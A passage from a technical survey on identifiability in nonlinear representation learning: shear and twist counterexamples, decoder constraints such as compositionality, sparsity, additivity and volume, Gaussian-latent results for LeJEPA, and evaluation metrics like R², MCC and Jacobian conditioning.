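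Let z₁ and z₂ be independent exponential variables with mean 1, and let two sensors read x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₂. Write s for the sum z₁ + z₂. Its density is s exp(−s), and given s, z₂ is uniform on (0, s). The construction therefore gives

y₁ = 1 − (1 + s) exp(−s) and y₂ = z₂/s.

These features are independent and uniform, but one is a function of the sum s of the latents and the other is a function of their ratio. The latents (1, 1) give (0.594, 0.5), and (0.5, 1.5) gives (0.594, 0.75). The Jacobian determinant is exp(−s), which is never zero, and the map is a diffeomorphism from the positive quadrant to the open unit square.

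Knowing the exact distribution of each latent doesn't help, as Hyvärinen and colleagues point out. Here, applying −ln(1 − y) to both features gives

s − ln(1 + s) and ln(s/z₁),

which are again independent exponential variables with mean 1. The latents (1, 1) become (0.901, 0.693). A model with these as its latents has the same latent distribution and the same data distribution as the true one.

Starting the construction with the second sensor instead yields 1 − exp(−z₂) and 1 − exp(−z₁), which are the true latents on another scale. Both orders give independent components, so independence does not determine which one to use. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the result absurd, since any observed variable could count as an independent component.

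### The shear

An even simpler map shows why the Jacobian argument cannot separate latents. The shear

(z₁, z₂) ↦ (z₁ + ψ(z₂), z₂)

has a Jacobian with rows (1, ψ′(z₂)) and (0, 1), so its determinant is 1 everywhere for any smooth function ψ. Its inverse subtracts ψ(z₂) from the first feature. If the latents are independent with equal variance and ψ(z₂) = 3z₂, then z₁ accounts for only a tenth of the variance of the first feature.

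*SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the shear to show that observations alone do not separate fixed latents from varying ones. With ψ(z₂) = z₂², the states (2, 1) and (2, 2) have the same first latent, but their first features are 3 and 6.

No condition on the Jacobian's rank or determinant alone can rule out an encoder that mixes the latents. Applying a shear to the features of any encoder that separates the latents produces one that mixes them, but the Jacobian keeps the same rank and determinant at every latent point.

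A shear usually changes the distribution of the features and may move them outside the unit square. A twist avoids both problems. It rotates each point inside a disc in the middle of the square about the disc's centre, by an angle that depends on the point's distance from the centre and falls smoothly to zero at the disc's edge. The determinant is again 1, so uniform features stay uniform, and points near the square's boundary don't move. Uniformity, properness and injectivity together therefore still allow the latents to mix.

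### How a constraint on the decoder acts on h

If a learned decoder f̂ reconstructs the data exactly, the earlier identity J_f̂ J_h = J_f can be written as

J_f̂(h(z)) = J_f(z) M(z), where M(z) = J_h(z)⁻¹.

Each column of the learned decoder's Jacobian is a linear combination of the columns of the true decoder's Jacobian, with coefficients from M. If both decoders must satisfy the same constraint, only some matrices M remain possible. The latents are separated only if M has exactly one nonzero entry in each row. For the shear, M has rows (1, −ψ′) and (0, 1), so the constraint has to rule out nonzero ψ′.

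### One object per pixel

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) impose the strongest constraint of this kind in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*. They group the latents into equal-sized slots, one for each object in a scene, and call a decoder compositional if at every latent point each pixel depends on at most one slot. The pixels that belong to each slot may change from scene to scene.

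They also need a condition that keeps a slot from containing two objects. A slot is irreducible if, however its pixels are divided into two groups, the ranks of the two groups' Jacobian rows add up to more than the rank of all the rows together. For example, three pixels with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are irreducible, because every division gives ranks 1 and 2, which add up to 3, while the total rank is 2. Without the third pixel, the ranks are 1 and 1, which add up to exactly the total rank of 2, so the slot contains two objects.

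The proof works because multiplying by the invertible matrix M does not change the rank of any set of rows:

1. Suppose the learned decoder assigns some pixels of an object to one learned slot and the rest to others. The two groups of rows then have nonzero entries in different columns of J_f̂, so their ranks add up exactly.
2. The same groups have the same ranks in J_f, which contradicts irreducibility. All pixels of an object therefore belong to a single learned slot.
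3. The object's rows in J_f have full rank within its own slot. For their product with M to vanish outside one learned slot, the corresponding rows of M must vanish there too.

M then has one nonzero block for each object. The argument needs no assumptions about the latent distribution, so the objects may be statistically dependent. But the learned code must have the same number of dimensions as the true one, and successful object-centric models often use more. Those models also don't explicitly optimise compositionality.

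### Sparse decoders with overlap

Different latents often affect some of the same observed variables. Yujia Zheng, Ignavier Ng and Kun Zhang proposed a weaker condition in 2022, called structural sparsity. In one form, which Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) restate in *DSReg*, each latent must be the only one that affects every variable in some set of observed variables. Training then minimizes the number of nonzero entries in the decoder's Jacobian, on the reasoning that mixing two latents spreads their effects over more observed variables.

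Consider the sensors

x = (z₁, exp(z₁) + z₂, z₂).

J_f has four entries that are not identically zero. After a shear with a nonconstant ψ, the column for the second feature has nonzero entries for all three sensors, which raises the total to five, so sparsity excludes this encoder.

It does not exclude every mixture. Let the features be z₁ and z₂ + exp(z₁). The matching decoder is

(ẑ₁, ẑ₂, ẑ₂ − exp(ẑ₁)),

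which also has four nonzero entries. It even satisfies structural sparsity, because only the first feature affects sensor 1 and only the second affects sensor 2. The contributions of z₁ to sensor 2 cancel in the new coordinates, which makes up for the entry that appears at sensor 3.

Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, exclude such cases with a separate condition that each learned feature must affect every observed variable that any latent in it affects. They expect this to hold when the mixing function is sufficiently nonlinear, but the mixing function in this example is also nonlinear. Also requiring the features to be independent would help if the latents are independent, because z₂ + exp(z₁) depends on z₁.

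Matthes and colleagues put several constraints in one framework, which defines latents by how they act on the observations rather than by how they are distributed. The strongest constraint requires different factors to affect disjoint sets of observed variables, as in a compositional decoder. A weaker one lets these sets overlap as long as neither contains the other. Another also allows overlap, but requires that any change of coordinates that mixes factors increases the number of nonzero entries. This condition is hard to turn into a training objective. In experiments, a penalty on overlap worked as a substitute when the overlap was small, but as the overlap grew, training was more likely to get stuck in poor solutions.

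### Additive decoders

Lachapelle and colleagues assume that the observation is a sum of contributions, one from each latent or block of latents. With single latents, f(z) = f₁(z₁) + … + fₙ(zₙ), so the mixed second derivatives of f are all zero. The learned decoder must have the same form. Let v = h⁻¹, so that f̂(ẑ) = f(v(ẑ)). Differentiating with respect to two different features gives

Σᵢ [fᵢ″ · (∂vᵢ/∂ẑ_j)(∂vᵢ/∂ẑ_k) + fᵢ′ · ∂²vᵢ/∂ẑ_j∂ẑ_k] = 0.

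These equations are of the same kind as the earlier ones from changing actions, except that each observed variable now supplies one. If the 2n vectors fᵢ′ and fᵢ″ are linearly independent, all the unknowns are zero, so each latent depends on at most one feature at any point. Lachapelle and colleagues call decoders that meet this condition "sufficiently nonlinear".

The four sensors (z₁, z₁², z₂, z₂²) satisfy the condition. If the features are the latents rotated by 45 degrees, then z₁² = (ẑ₁ + ẑ₂)²/2, which contains the product ẑ₁ẑ₂ and is not additive. With only the linear sensors (z₁, z₂), every rotation would leave the decoder additive. The curvature in the mixing function therefore separates the latents here, although it makes ICA difficult.

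The latents may be dependent, and training need not cover all their combinations. If the training images show each of two balls at every height, but never both high at once, an additive decoder can still generate an image with both high. Real scenes are often not additive, since one object can hide another. Additivity also depends on the measurement scale. If a camera applies a nonlinear brightness curve to the sum, one has to know the curve and undo it first.

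### Angles and volumes

Some constraints allow every latent to affect every observed variable. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) combines independent latents with a decoder whose Jacobian columns are perpendicular. The perpendicularity condition excludes the shear if f is the identity, because the columns (1, 0) and (−ψ′, 1) are perpendicular only where ψ′ = 0.

Polar coordinates show what it still allows. Let f be the identity on the plane, and let the features be the distance r from the origin and the angle θ. The decoder (r cos θ, r sin θ) has columns (cos θ, sin θ) and (−r sin θ, r cos θ), which are perpendicular. If the latents are independent standard normal variables, r and θ are independent as well. So the features satisfy both requirements, yet each one depends on both latents. (The angle jumps along one ray, which has probability zero.)

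Also constraining the lengths of the columns narrows the class further. If all columns have the same length at each point, the decoder and h are both conformal, meaning that they preserve angles. In three or more dimensions, h must then be a combination of shifts, rotations, reflections, rescalings and inversions in spheres, by a theorem of Joseph Liouville. In the plane, far more maps are possible, such as (z₁² − z₂², 2z₁z₂) on the half-plane z₁ > 0. If all columns have length 1, h preserves the length of every small step, so on a connected domain it is a rotation or reflection followed by a shift. Even then, individual latents remain mixed, and Matthes and colleagues conclude that separating them requires assumptions about their distribution.

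Volume preservation is a much weaker constraint. If both decoders scale all volumes by a constant factor, the determinant of J_h is constant, but this doesn't rule out the shear or the twist, which also have constant determinants. Volume preservation is more useful when combined with conditions that change the latent distribution, because the unknown determinant then drops out of the comparison between true and learned densities. For ten Gaussian latents with fixed means and changing variances, ten conditions are enough instead of eleven, since none has to serve as a reference.

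Nguyen and Fu maximise volume instead of fixing it, while limiting the sum of absolute values in each row of J_f̂. For example, with two latents and four sensors, the rows of J_f could be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Multiplying by M turns these into the rows of M and their negatives, so a limit of 1 applies to each row of M. The determinant of M is at most the product of the lengths of its rows, so it is at most 1. It reaches 1 only if the rows are perpendicular and each has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. A rotation by 45 degrees has rows whose absolute values sum to 1.414, and shrinking them to the limit reduces the determinant from 1 to ½.

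The observed variables' gradients don't have to lie along the axes. In two dimensions, the gradients whose components have absolute values summing to at most 1 form a diamond. The method requires the observed variables' gradients to be spread out enough that their convex hull contains the largest circle that fits inside the diamond. The hull's boundary must touch this circle only at the midpoints of the diamond's sides. The diamond may be stretched differently along each axis, and the stretching may vary from point to point.

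The published proof needs a stronger condition than the one Nguyen and Fu state. It assumes that rescaling each latent separately can attain the maximal volume at every point, which is possible only if the stretching along each latent's axis depends on that latent alone. Their condition allows this stretching to depend on all the latents.

In the most complex simulations, with five latents and 60 observed variables, the method's average R² between true and recovered latents was 0.87, compared with 0.60 for a sparsity penalty, 0.53 for perpendicular columns and 0.47 for a plain autoencoder. The simulated latents had deliberately diverse influences, which favours the method.

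### From one nonzero entry to a fixed permutation

Several of these proofs show that at each latent point, every row of M, and hence of J_h, has exactly one nonzero entry. Because J_h has full rank, no column can be all zeros, so each column also has exactly one nonzero entry. J_h is therefore a permutation matrix with rescaled entries at each point.

If J_h is continuous and the latent domain is connected, the permutation is the same at every point. Nonzero entries of J_h stay nonzero nearby, so every point has a neighbourhood with the same permutation, and the points sharing a given permutation form an open set. A connected domain cannot be split into several disjoint, nonempty open sets, so only one permutation occurs. If a proof establishes one nonzero entry per row only at almost every point, continuity extends this to the rest, because a row with two nonzero entries at one point would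 have two throughout a neighbourhood, contradicting the almost-everywhere result.

Full rank is essential here. Remove the quadrant where z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 from the plane, and let a feature be

max(z₁, 0)² + max(z₂, 0)².

The feature equals z₁² where z₁ is positive and z₂² where z₂ is positive, and its gradient never has more than one nonzero entry. It switches from depending on one latent to depending on the other through the region where both are negative, where its gradient is zero and J_h loses rank. On a disconnected domain, the feature can make the same switch without J_h losing rank.

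A fixed permutation still doesn't guarantee that each feature is a function of one latent. A C-shaped domain gives a counterexample. Its two arms have z₁ in (0, 2), with z₂ in (0, 1) for the lower arm and in (2, 3) for the upper one. A vertical bar with z₁ in (0, 1) joins them. The second feature is z₂. The first is z₁, except in the part of the upper arm with z₁ > 1, where it is z₁ + (z₁ − 1)². The Jacobian is diagonal with positive entries everywhere. But when z₁ = 1.5, the first feature is 1.5 in the lower arm and 1.75 in the upper one, so it also depends on z₂.

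Local separation does not extend to the whole domain in this example because the points with z₁ = 1.5 form two separate pieces. Matthes and colleagues prove that it does extend if the mixing function is locally injective, the domain is path-connected, and every set obtained by fixing one factor is path-connected. Boxes and other convex open sets satisfy the last two conditions. The domain may not satisfy them if the latents are dependent and some combinations of their values never occur.

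### Gaussian latents

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, reduce the ambiguity to an orthogonal map without using the Jacobian. LeJEPA trains an encoder to give similar features to related observations, such as successive video frames, while a second term pushes the features towards a standard normal distribution. The theorem assumes that the n latents are independent standard normal variables and that the related state is

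z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh standard normal noise and ρ lies between 0 and 1. Among all maps h with standard normal features, the average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² is at least 2(1 − ρ)n. It equals this bound only if h(z) = Qz for an orthogonal matrix Q.

The proof splits each feature into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, using the Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another under a normal distribution. A part of degree d has correlation ρᵈ between z and z′. If the parts contribute fractions w₁, w₂, … of the feature's variance, its correlation is

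w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ,

with equality only if the feature is linear. For ρ = 0.9, a linear feature of variance 1 has a loss of 2(1 − 0.9) = 0.2. A shear-like feature that is half z₁ and half (z₂² − 1)/√2 by variance has correlation 0.855 and a loss of 0.29. Nonlinear mixing therefore costs something even when h is a diffeomorphism with determinant 1. The theorem also doesn't require h to be continuous.

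Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. Among worlds with independent latents, a stationary distribution and additive noise, only Gaussian latents guarantee linear recovery. For example, if a latent z diffuses at a constant rate between reflecting walls at −1 and 1, its distribution is uniform and its most predictable feature is sin(πz/2), a monotonic but curved function of z. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) extends the result to other latent spaces where linear functions are the most predictable. A uniform distribution on a sphere is one example, and the converse doesn't rule it out because its coordinates are not independent.

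The assumption that all latents have the same ρ matters as much as the Gaussian shape. Suppose two Gaussian latents have correlations 0.99 and 0.9. The features z₁ and z₂ have a loss of 0.22. The features z₁ and (z₁² − 1)/√2 are also uncorrelated with variance 1, but have a loss of only 0.06. A method that controls only the covariance of the features would therefore drop the second latent. Requiring the features to be jointly normal excludes this pair, since the first feature determines the second.

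Klindt and colleagues found a similar result when they trained LeJEPA on images of a simulated two-joint arm under a goal-directed policy. The joint angles had correlations of 0.999 and 0.996 between frames two steps apart, and the encoder recovered the first angle with an R² of 0.73 and the second with an R² of 0.01. The same explanation fits, because the square of 0.999 exceeds 0.996, but the angles were also not Gaussian. On synthetic data that satisfied the assumptions, R² stayed above 0.999 with up to 2,048 latents.

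Unlike the full-rank results, this theorem has a useful approximate version. If the loss exceeds its minimum by δ and the covariance of the features differs from the identity by ε, the average of ‖h(z) − Qz‖² is at most

D + (ε + D)², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)).

With δ = ε = 0.01, the bound rises from 0.06 at ρ = 0.9 to 0.77 at ρ = 0.99, because nearly identical pairs make it hard to distinguish linear features from curved ones. The bound applies to an average, so h can still be constant on a small region.

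### Removing the rotation

An orthogonal map can still mix all the latents, and no test of the features' distribution can detect this, because rotating z and z′ together leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Hua and colleagues remove part of the ambiguity by using pairs that share some latents. This separates the shared latents from the changing ones, but each group is still determined only up to a rotation.

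Zheng and colleagues use the decoder's sparsity instead. They assume that no two latents affect the same set of observed variables. Their method, DSReg, takes features that already equal Qz and searches for the rotation that minimises the number of nonzero entries in the Jacobian of x with respect to the rotated features. It estimates this Jacobian without training a decoder to reconstruct the data.

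A second assumption excludes cancellation: for each observed variable, no fixed weighted sum of its nonzero partial derivatives may vanish everywhere. The footprint of a rotated feature is then the union of the footprints of all latents in it. The rest of the proof is short:

1. A rotation is invertible, so one can pair each rotated feature with a different latent that it contains. The feature's footprint includes its partner's.
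2. The total number of entries is therefore smallest only if each footprint equals the partner's. Any other latent in the feature must have a smaller footprint that lies inside it.
3. After sorting the latents by the size of their footprints, the rotation matrix is triangular. An orthogonal triangular matrix is diagonal with entries 1 and −1.

Only the order and signs of the latents remain unknown. Because of the last step, one latent's footprint may contain another's here, which structural sparsity does not allow. If the remaining ambiguity were an arbitrary invertible matrix, a triangular mixture of the latents could remain.

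For example, with the sensors (z₁ + exp(z₂), z₂), the latents have footprints {1} and {1, 2}, so the Jacobian has three nonzero entries. Every rotation that mixes the latents raises the count to four. With the linear sensors (z₁ + z₂, z₂), the features (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 also give three entries, because the second feature's effects on the first sensor through z₁ and z₂ cancel. These features then score the same as the true latents under the criterion.

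### Assumptions that the data cannot confirm

| Assumption | What remains of h | A case that breaks the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel depends on one irreducible object | one invertible map per object, in any order | one object's shadow falls on another |
| Sparse footprints, neither containing the other, without cancellation | one function per latent, in any order | a lamp affects every pixel |
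| Additive, sufficiently nonlinear decoder | one invertible map per latent or block, in any order | one object hides another |
| Jacobian columns perpendicular, with length 1 | a rotation or reflection plus a shift | a latent affects the image more at some values than at others |
| Diverse influences | one function per latent, in any order | a latent never lowers any sensor reading |
| Independent Gaussian latents with equal ρ | a rotation or reflection | one latent changes faster than another |
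| The previous row, plus distinct footprints without cancellation | a new order and sign changes | two lamps each affect every pixel |

Data can refute some of these assumptions. If no additive decoder with n features can reconstruct the observations, for instance, the mixing function is not additive. But a perfect fit does not confirm the assumption. Suppose that four sensors in the circuit from the beginning read

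x = (u, u², w, w²), where u = T + I² and w = I,

with T the temperature and I the current. An additive decoder with features u and w reconstructs the readings exactly and is sufficiently nonlinear. The method returns T + I² as a single latent, and no further readings from these sensors would reveal the mistake. The theorem is correct, but its assumption fails for this circuit, because (T + I²)² is not a sum of a function of T and a function of I.

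The Gaussian assumption has the same limitation. Klindt and colleagues call it "unknowable from observations alone" and defend it with the general argument that latents that matter for a task often combine many small influences, and such sums tend to be Gaussian. This is more plausible for some quantities than others, and the angles of their simulated arm were an exception. Justifying any of these constraints requires knowledge of how the data arise, such as the physics of the sensors, or experiments that change one latent at a time.

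## Tests on trained encoders

In a simulation, the researcher generates the latents and can therefore compare them directly with a trained encoder's features. Such tests show which encoders training produces, out of the many that a theorem allows or fails to exclude.

### Two directions of prediction

The usual score is R², the share of a variable's variance that a predictor explains:

R² = 1 − (average squared error)/(variance).

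It is 1 for exact predictions and 0 for a predictor that does no better than always guessing the mean. Predicting the latents from the features tests injectivity, because no predictor can separate two latent states with the same features. Predicting the features from a block of latents tests whether anything else is mixed in. (Using all the latents would be pointless, since without noise the features are always a function of them.)

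For example, let the content c and the style s be independent standard normal variables:

| Features | R² for c, given the features | R² for the features, given c |
|---|---|---|
| c³ | 1 | 1 |
| c² | 0 | 1 |
| (c, s) | 1 | 0.5 on average |
| c + s | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only c³ passes both tests. It is injective, but its derivative is zero at c = 0, so perfect scores in both directions do not establish that the Jacobian has full rank.

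Linear regression tests recovery up to an affine map, while a more flexible predictor such as kernel ridge regression tests recovery up to any invertible map. Neither detects mixing among the latents, because rotating the features leaves the scores unchanged.

To detect mixing, researchers use the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each feature with one latent and averages the absolute correlations of the best pairing. The score that random mixing produces depends on the number of latents. With two independent latents of equal variance, a random rotation has an average MCC of 0.90, so a score of 0.9 is little evidence that the encoder has separated them. With 128 latents, random mixing scores only about 0.28, according to a formula that Zheng and colleagues use as a baseline. The ordinary correlation is also lower when the relationship between a feature and its latent is curved.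 If z is standard normal, its correlation with z³ is 0.77, although the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values, is 1.

### Rare collisions

R² is an average over latent states, so collisions in a rare region hardly lower it. Let a latent be uniform on (0, 1), and suppose that a fraction ε of its states share their features with some other state. The best predictor is exact everywhere else, and its average squared error on the colliding states is at most 1/4. The variance of the latent is 1/12, so

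R² ≥ 1 − 3ε.

If one state in a thousand collides with another, R² is at least 0.997, however far apart the colliding states are. The test sample may also miss the region where states collide. With 10,000 test points, the chance of missing a region of probability 0.0001 is 37%.

Averaging over latents hides failures too. An average of 0.98 over five latents is compatible with four perfect scores and one of 0.90.

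### Content and style in simulated data

In 2021, von Kügelgen and colleagues tested their theory on five content and five style latents. The content was normally distributed. Given the content, the style was normal with mean a + Bc, so the matrix B controlled how strongly style depended on content. A three-layer network with leaky ReLU units served as the mixing function. The encoder had five features and learned from pairs with the same content, using a contrastive loss. Kernel ridge regression then predicted the latents from the features, with these averages over three runs:

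| Chance that a style variable changes | Dependence among latents | Content R² | Style R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | none | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | within each block | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | within each block, and style depends on content | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The two increases in the style score have different causes. In the third row, content and style are independent, so features that held only content could not predict style. The score of 0.37 therefore means that style information leaked into the features. Von Kügelgen and colleagues explain that dependence within the content block lowers its effective dimension. Three features already captured nearly all the content, and the encoder used the spare capacity for style.

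The further rise to 0.80 need not mean more leakage, because even perfectly recovered content predicts style that depends on it. Only a score above the one achieved with the true content indicates leakage. Predicting the features from the true content would be a more direct test, since any leaked style would lower the resulting score.

Linear regression recovered the content almost as well, with R² between 0.97 and 1.00. This is a much stronger result than the theorem guarantees. The loss allows any invertible map of the content and, with five content variables, also the two-to-one maps described earlier, which would have lowered the score considerably. Yet training found nearly affine encoders in these runs. Something other than the loss must favour them, perhaps the networks' bias towards simple functions, but the Jacobian argument does not cover this.

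### Rendered images

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also rendered images of seven kinds of object, with latents for position, rotation, lighting and colour. They created pairs in two ways. One was to change some latents and render the scene again, as the theory assumes. The other was to alter the image itself, as practitioners do. The encoder had eight features. The results for four kinds of pair were as follows, with classification accuracy for the object class and R² for the rest:

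| Difference within a pair | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Background hue | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New hues, rendered again | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Colour distortion of the image | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

When small crops were the only augmentation, the encoder kept only the background hue, and its accuracy on the object class was no better than guessing among the seven classes. Adding colour distortion stopped the encoder from using hue as a shortcut, and the class could then be predicted perfectly from its output.

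The first row is the fairest test of the theory because the encoder has eight features for eight content variables. Only the hues change, so the class, the three position coordinates, the spotlight position and the three rotation angles are all content. The encoder discarded the hues, as the theory predicts, but it did not keep all the content. R² was 0.30 for rotation and 0.15 for one position coordinate. A layer with 100 units just before the output still predicted that coordinate with an R² of 0.88, so most of the information about it was lost in the last step.

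Zimmermann and colleagues used similar images, with a single object and ten independent latents. They drew the pairs from a known distribution of latents instead of altering the images. When the features were confined to a box, like the latents, a linear predictor reached an R² of 0.97, and MCC was 0.98. Without the box, R² was 0.96 but MCC fell to 0.55, so the encoder still recovered the latents up to an affine map but mixed them. When the features had to lie on a sphere, R² was 0.66. With ordinary image alterations instead of the known pair distribution, it was 0.46.

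Linear regression on the raw pixels reached only 0.05 on this data set, although a network trained with the true latents as labels reached 0.99. The pixels determine the latents, but not linearly. A low score can therefore result from a weak predictor instead of lost information.

In the simulations with ten latents, R² stayed above 0.98 under many violations of the assumptions, such as normal instead of uniform latents. It fell sharply once the latents were more concentrated than the differences within pairs, because the loss then no longer distinguished related observations from unrelated ones.

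### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Nguyen and Fu tested their volume criterion on several mixtures, including a linear mixture of dependent normal latents, which methods that rely on independence cannot separate. With five latents and 60 observed variables, the criterion reached an average R² of 0.92 for individual latents, compared with 0.42 for a plain autoencoder. They also simulated the activity of 178 mouse genes controlled by five regulators. Each learned feature had an R² of about 1 with one regulator and about 0 with the others. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) was close to 1, compared with 0.66 for a sparsity penalty and 0.57 for the autoencoder.

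The sparsity penalty did better than the volume criterion when there were few observed variables. With three latents and five observed variables, its R² was 0.78, compared with 0.64. Nguyen and Fu chose the strength of each penalty using separate data with known latents, which someone working with real data would not have.

Liu and colleagues varied the assumptions of their theorem about changing actions one at a time and measured MCC with rank correlations:

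- **Number of actions.** MCC rose from 0.857 with five actions to 0.959 with fifty. With five latents, the fewest they report, the theorem needs 11 actions. Five actions cannot satisfy it, but recovery was still fairly good.
- **Kind of change.** Recovery was worse when the actions changed only the means or only the variances of the latents.
- **Invertible observations.** As they removed observed variables, MCC fell from 0.958 to 0.531.
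- **Noise.** Replacing Gaussian noise with heavier-tailed noise made little difference, while uniform noise did more harm.

The best weighting of the loss lies outside the range the theorem covers. The training loss gives weight α to prediction and 1 − α to a contrastive term that replaces entropy. If the contrastive term is treated as entropy, the theorem's condition λ > 1 means α < 0.5. MCC was low throughout that range and peaked at 0.948 near α = 0.51, which corresponds to λ ≈ 0.96. The experiments support the idea that varied actions help separate latents, but they don't confirm the derivation.

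They also trained encoders on images from four simulated control tasks. On one of them, an earlier method, PLDM, had an R² of 0.989 for the full state but an MCC of only 0.485. Its features together contained nearly all the information about the state, but individual features mixed the latents.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained on videos of three robots and predicted the features of two unfamiliar ones up to 20 steps ahead, with R² above 0.90. This score measures how well the predicted features match the encoder's own later features. An encoder that left out every latent that is hard to predict could also score well, so the result is evidence that the predictions are useful, not that the encoder recovered the latents.

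### Full rank with almost no margin

A nonzero determinant can coexist with an encoder that is useless in practice. The largest and smallest singular values of J_h, σ_max and σ_min, are the largest and smallest factors by which it stretches a direction in latent space. Full rank means that σ_min is positive. If the features contain a small error e, the inferred latents are wrong by about J_h⁻¹e, whose length is at most

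‖e‖/σ_min.

The diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 0.01 has determinant 1, but its smallest singular value, σ_min, is 0.01, so an error of 0.01 in the second feature becomes an error of 1 in the second latent. If that latent is standard normal and the feature has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, R² for the latent falls from 1 to 0.5.

Rounding can have the same effect. The features (100z₁, 100z₁ + 0.01z₂) also have determinant 1, but recovering z₂ requires subtracting two nearly equal numbers. At z₁ = 1, both are close to 100, where 16-bit half-precision numbers are spaced 0.0625 apart. If |z₂| is less than about 3, both features round to the same number and z₂ can't be recovered.

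A small determinant doesn't necessarily mean that inverting the map will greatly amplify errors. If a ten-by-ten Jacobian has all its singular values equal to 0.1, its determinant is 10⁻¹⁰, but inverting the map amplifies small errors only tenfold.

The density bound controls the determinant, which for m = n is the product of the singular values up to sign. This gives

σ_min ≥ |det J_h|/σ_max^(n−1).

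If the Jacobian for ten latents has determinant 1 and stretches no direction by more than a factor of 10, it must stretch every direction by a factor of at least 10⁻⁹. This bound is so small that proving full rank this way may not guarantee a useful distance from singularity.

The smallest singular value is also the distance, in spectral norm, to the nearest matrix without full rank. If an estimated Jacobian has an error of at most e in this norm, the true Jacobian is guaranteed to have full rank only if the estimate's smallest singular value exceeds e.

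### Errors in estimated Jacobians

Zheng and colleagues' method, DSReg, relies on Jacobian estimates to search for the rotation with the sparsest Jacobian. To estimate the Jacobian at a point, it finds the point's k nearest neighbours in feature space and fits a linear regression of observations on features to them.

The number of neighbours must exceed the number of latents. If there are fewer neighbours than latents, the estimated Jacobian lacks full rank even if the true one has it. If the numbers are equal, the regression amplifies noise and the method also fails. Zheng and colleagues recommend using 1.5 times as many neighbours as latents. With this ratio and 2,048 latents, MCC was 0.82, compared with about 0.09 for random mixing.

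Their robustness theorem allows an error of length at most ε in each row of the Jacobian. It counts an entry as nonzero if its absolute value exceeds a threshold τ > ε at a set of latent points with positive probability. Every rotation that minimises this count is within distance δ of the correct answer, up to order and signs, if

τ + ε < σ ρ(δ).

Two quantities on the right describe the true mixing function. σ measures how far the effects of different latents on the same observed variable are from cancelling. It is the smallest root-mean-square value, across all observed variables, that a weighted sum of one variable's nonzero derivatives can have when the squared weights add up to 1. The function ρ(δ) measures how clearly a rotation at least δ away from every correct answer must show up as extra nonzero entries.

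For the two sensors (z₁ + sin z₂, z₂ + sin z₂), Zheng and colleagues compute σ ≈ 0.374 and ρ(0.4) ≈ 0.28, whose product is about 0.105. Since τ must exceed ε, the theorem allows row errors of at most about 0.05, while the derivatives are of order 1. A distance of 0.4 corresponds to a rotation of 16 degrees, at which 8% of each feature's variance comes from the wrong latent.

The bound is conservative. Across a grid of thresholds and noise levels, the search succeeded wherever the theorem guarantees success, and also in some cases where it does not. With 16 latents, MCC stayed above 0.99 at noise levels up to 0.20. However, the theorem concerns the number of nonzero entries, while the method minimises the sum of their absolute values. The theorem also requires the error to be bounded at almost every latent point, which estimates at selected points cannot establish.

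On rendered images of simple shapes, the rotation raised MCC from 0.640 to 0.921 over twenty runs. In a simulation with eight latents, linear regression from all the features gave an R² of 0.988 both before and after the rotation. A harder test used only one feature per latent and eight labelled examples. In that test, predictions were worse than guessing the mean before the rotation, but almost as good as those from all the features after it.

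### Checks on real data

The true latents are unknown for real data, so R² and MCC cannot be computed. The Jacobian of h cannot be computed either, because f is unknown, but its rank can be estimated at individual observations. As shown earlier, when J_f has full rank, J_h has full rank if and only if J_g maps no nonzero vector tangent to the data surface to zero. One can test this by checking whether J_g T has rank n, where the n columns of T form an orthonormal basis for the tangent space at the observation. Automatic differentiation gives J_g, and T can be estimated from nearby observations, given a good guess of n and enough neighbours in a region where the data surface is almost flat.

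The singular values of J_g T measure how much the encoder stretches changes in the data, but not how much h stretches changes in the latents. If g is the identity and f multiplies one latent by 100 and the other by 0.01, J_g T stretches no direction, but J_h is badly conditioned. The data alone do not determine how much f stretches each latent.

Other checks cover different parts of the argument:

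| Check | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | distant observations with the same features | flat directions and mixing |
| Singular values of J_g T | directions in the data that the encoder flattens | the scale of the latents |
| Search for distant observations with nearly equal features | collisions within the sample | collisions outside it |
| log det(J_f̂ᵀJ_f̂) for a learned decoder | features that barely affect the decoder's output | whether the features are the true latents |
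| Comparison of several training runs | ambiguity that the loss leaves | errors common to all runs |

Nguyen and Fu use the determinant in the fourth row as their training objective. The search in the third row tests injectivity most directly. It can refute injectivity with a single confirmed collision but cannot prove it.

### Between the sampled points

Even exact Jacobians at a million points do not determine the rank anywhere else. With one latent on (0, 1), let

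h(z) = z + sin(2000πz)/(1000π)

and take samples at z = 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.999. At every sample, h(z) equals z exactly and the derivative is 3. Halfway between two samples, the derivative is −1, so h folds back and is not injective. The wave never exceeds 0.00032, so R² is almost 1 as well.

Full rank at the samples can be extended to the points between them only with a limit on how fast the Jacobian can change. If the Jacobian changes by at most L times the distance between two points, a smallest singular value of s at a sample guarantees full rank within a distance of s/L. In this example, L is about 12,600 and the derivative at each sample is 3, so the slope is guaranteed to be positive only within 0.00024 of each sample, which doesn't reach the midpoints 0.0005 away.

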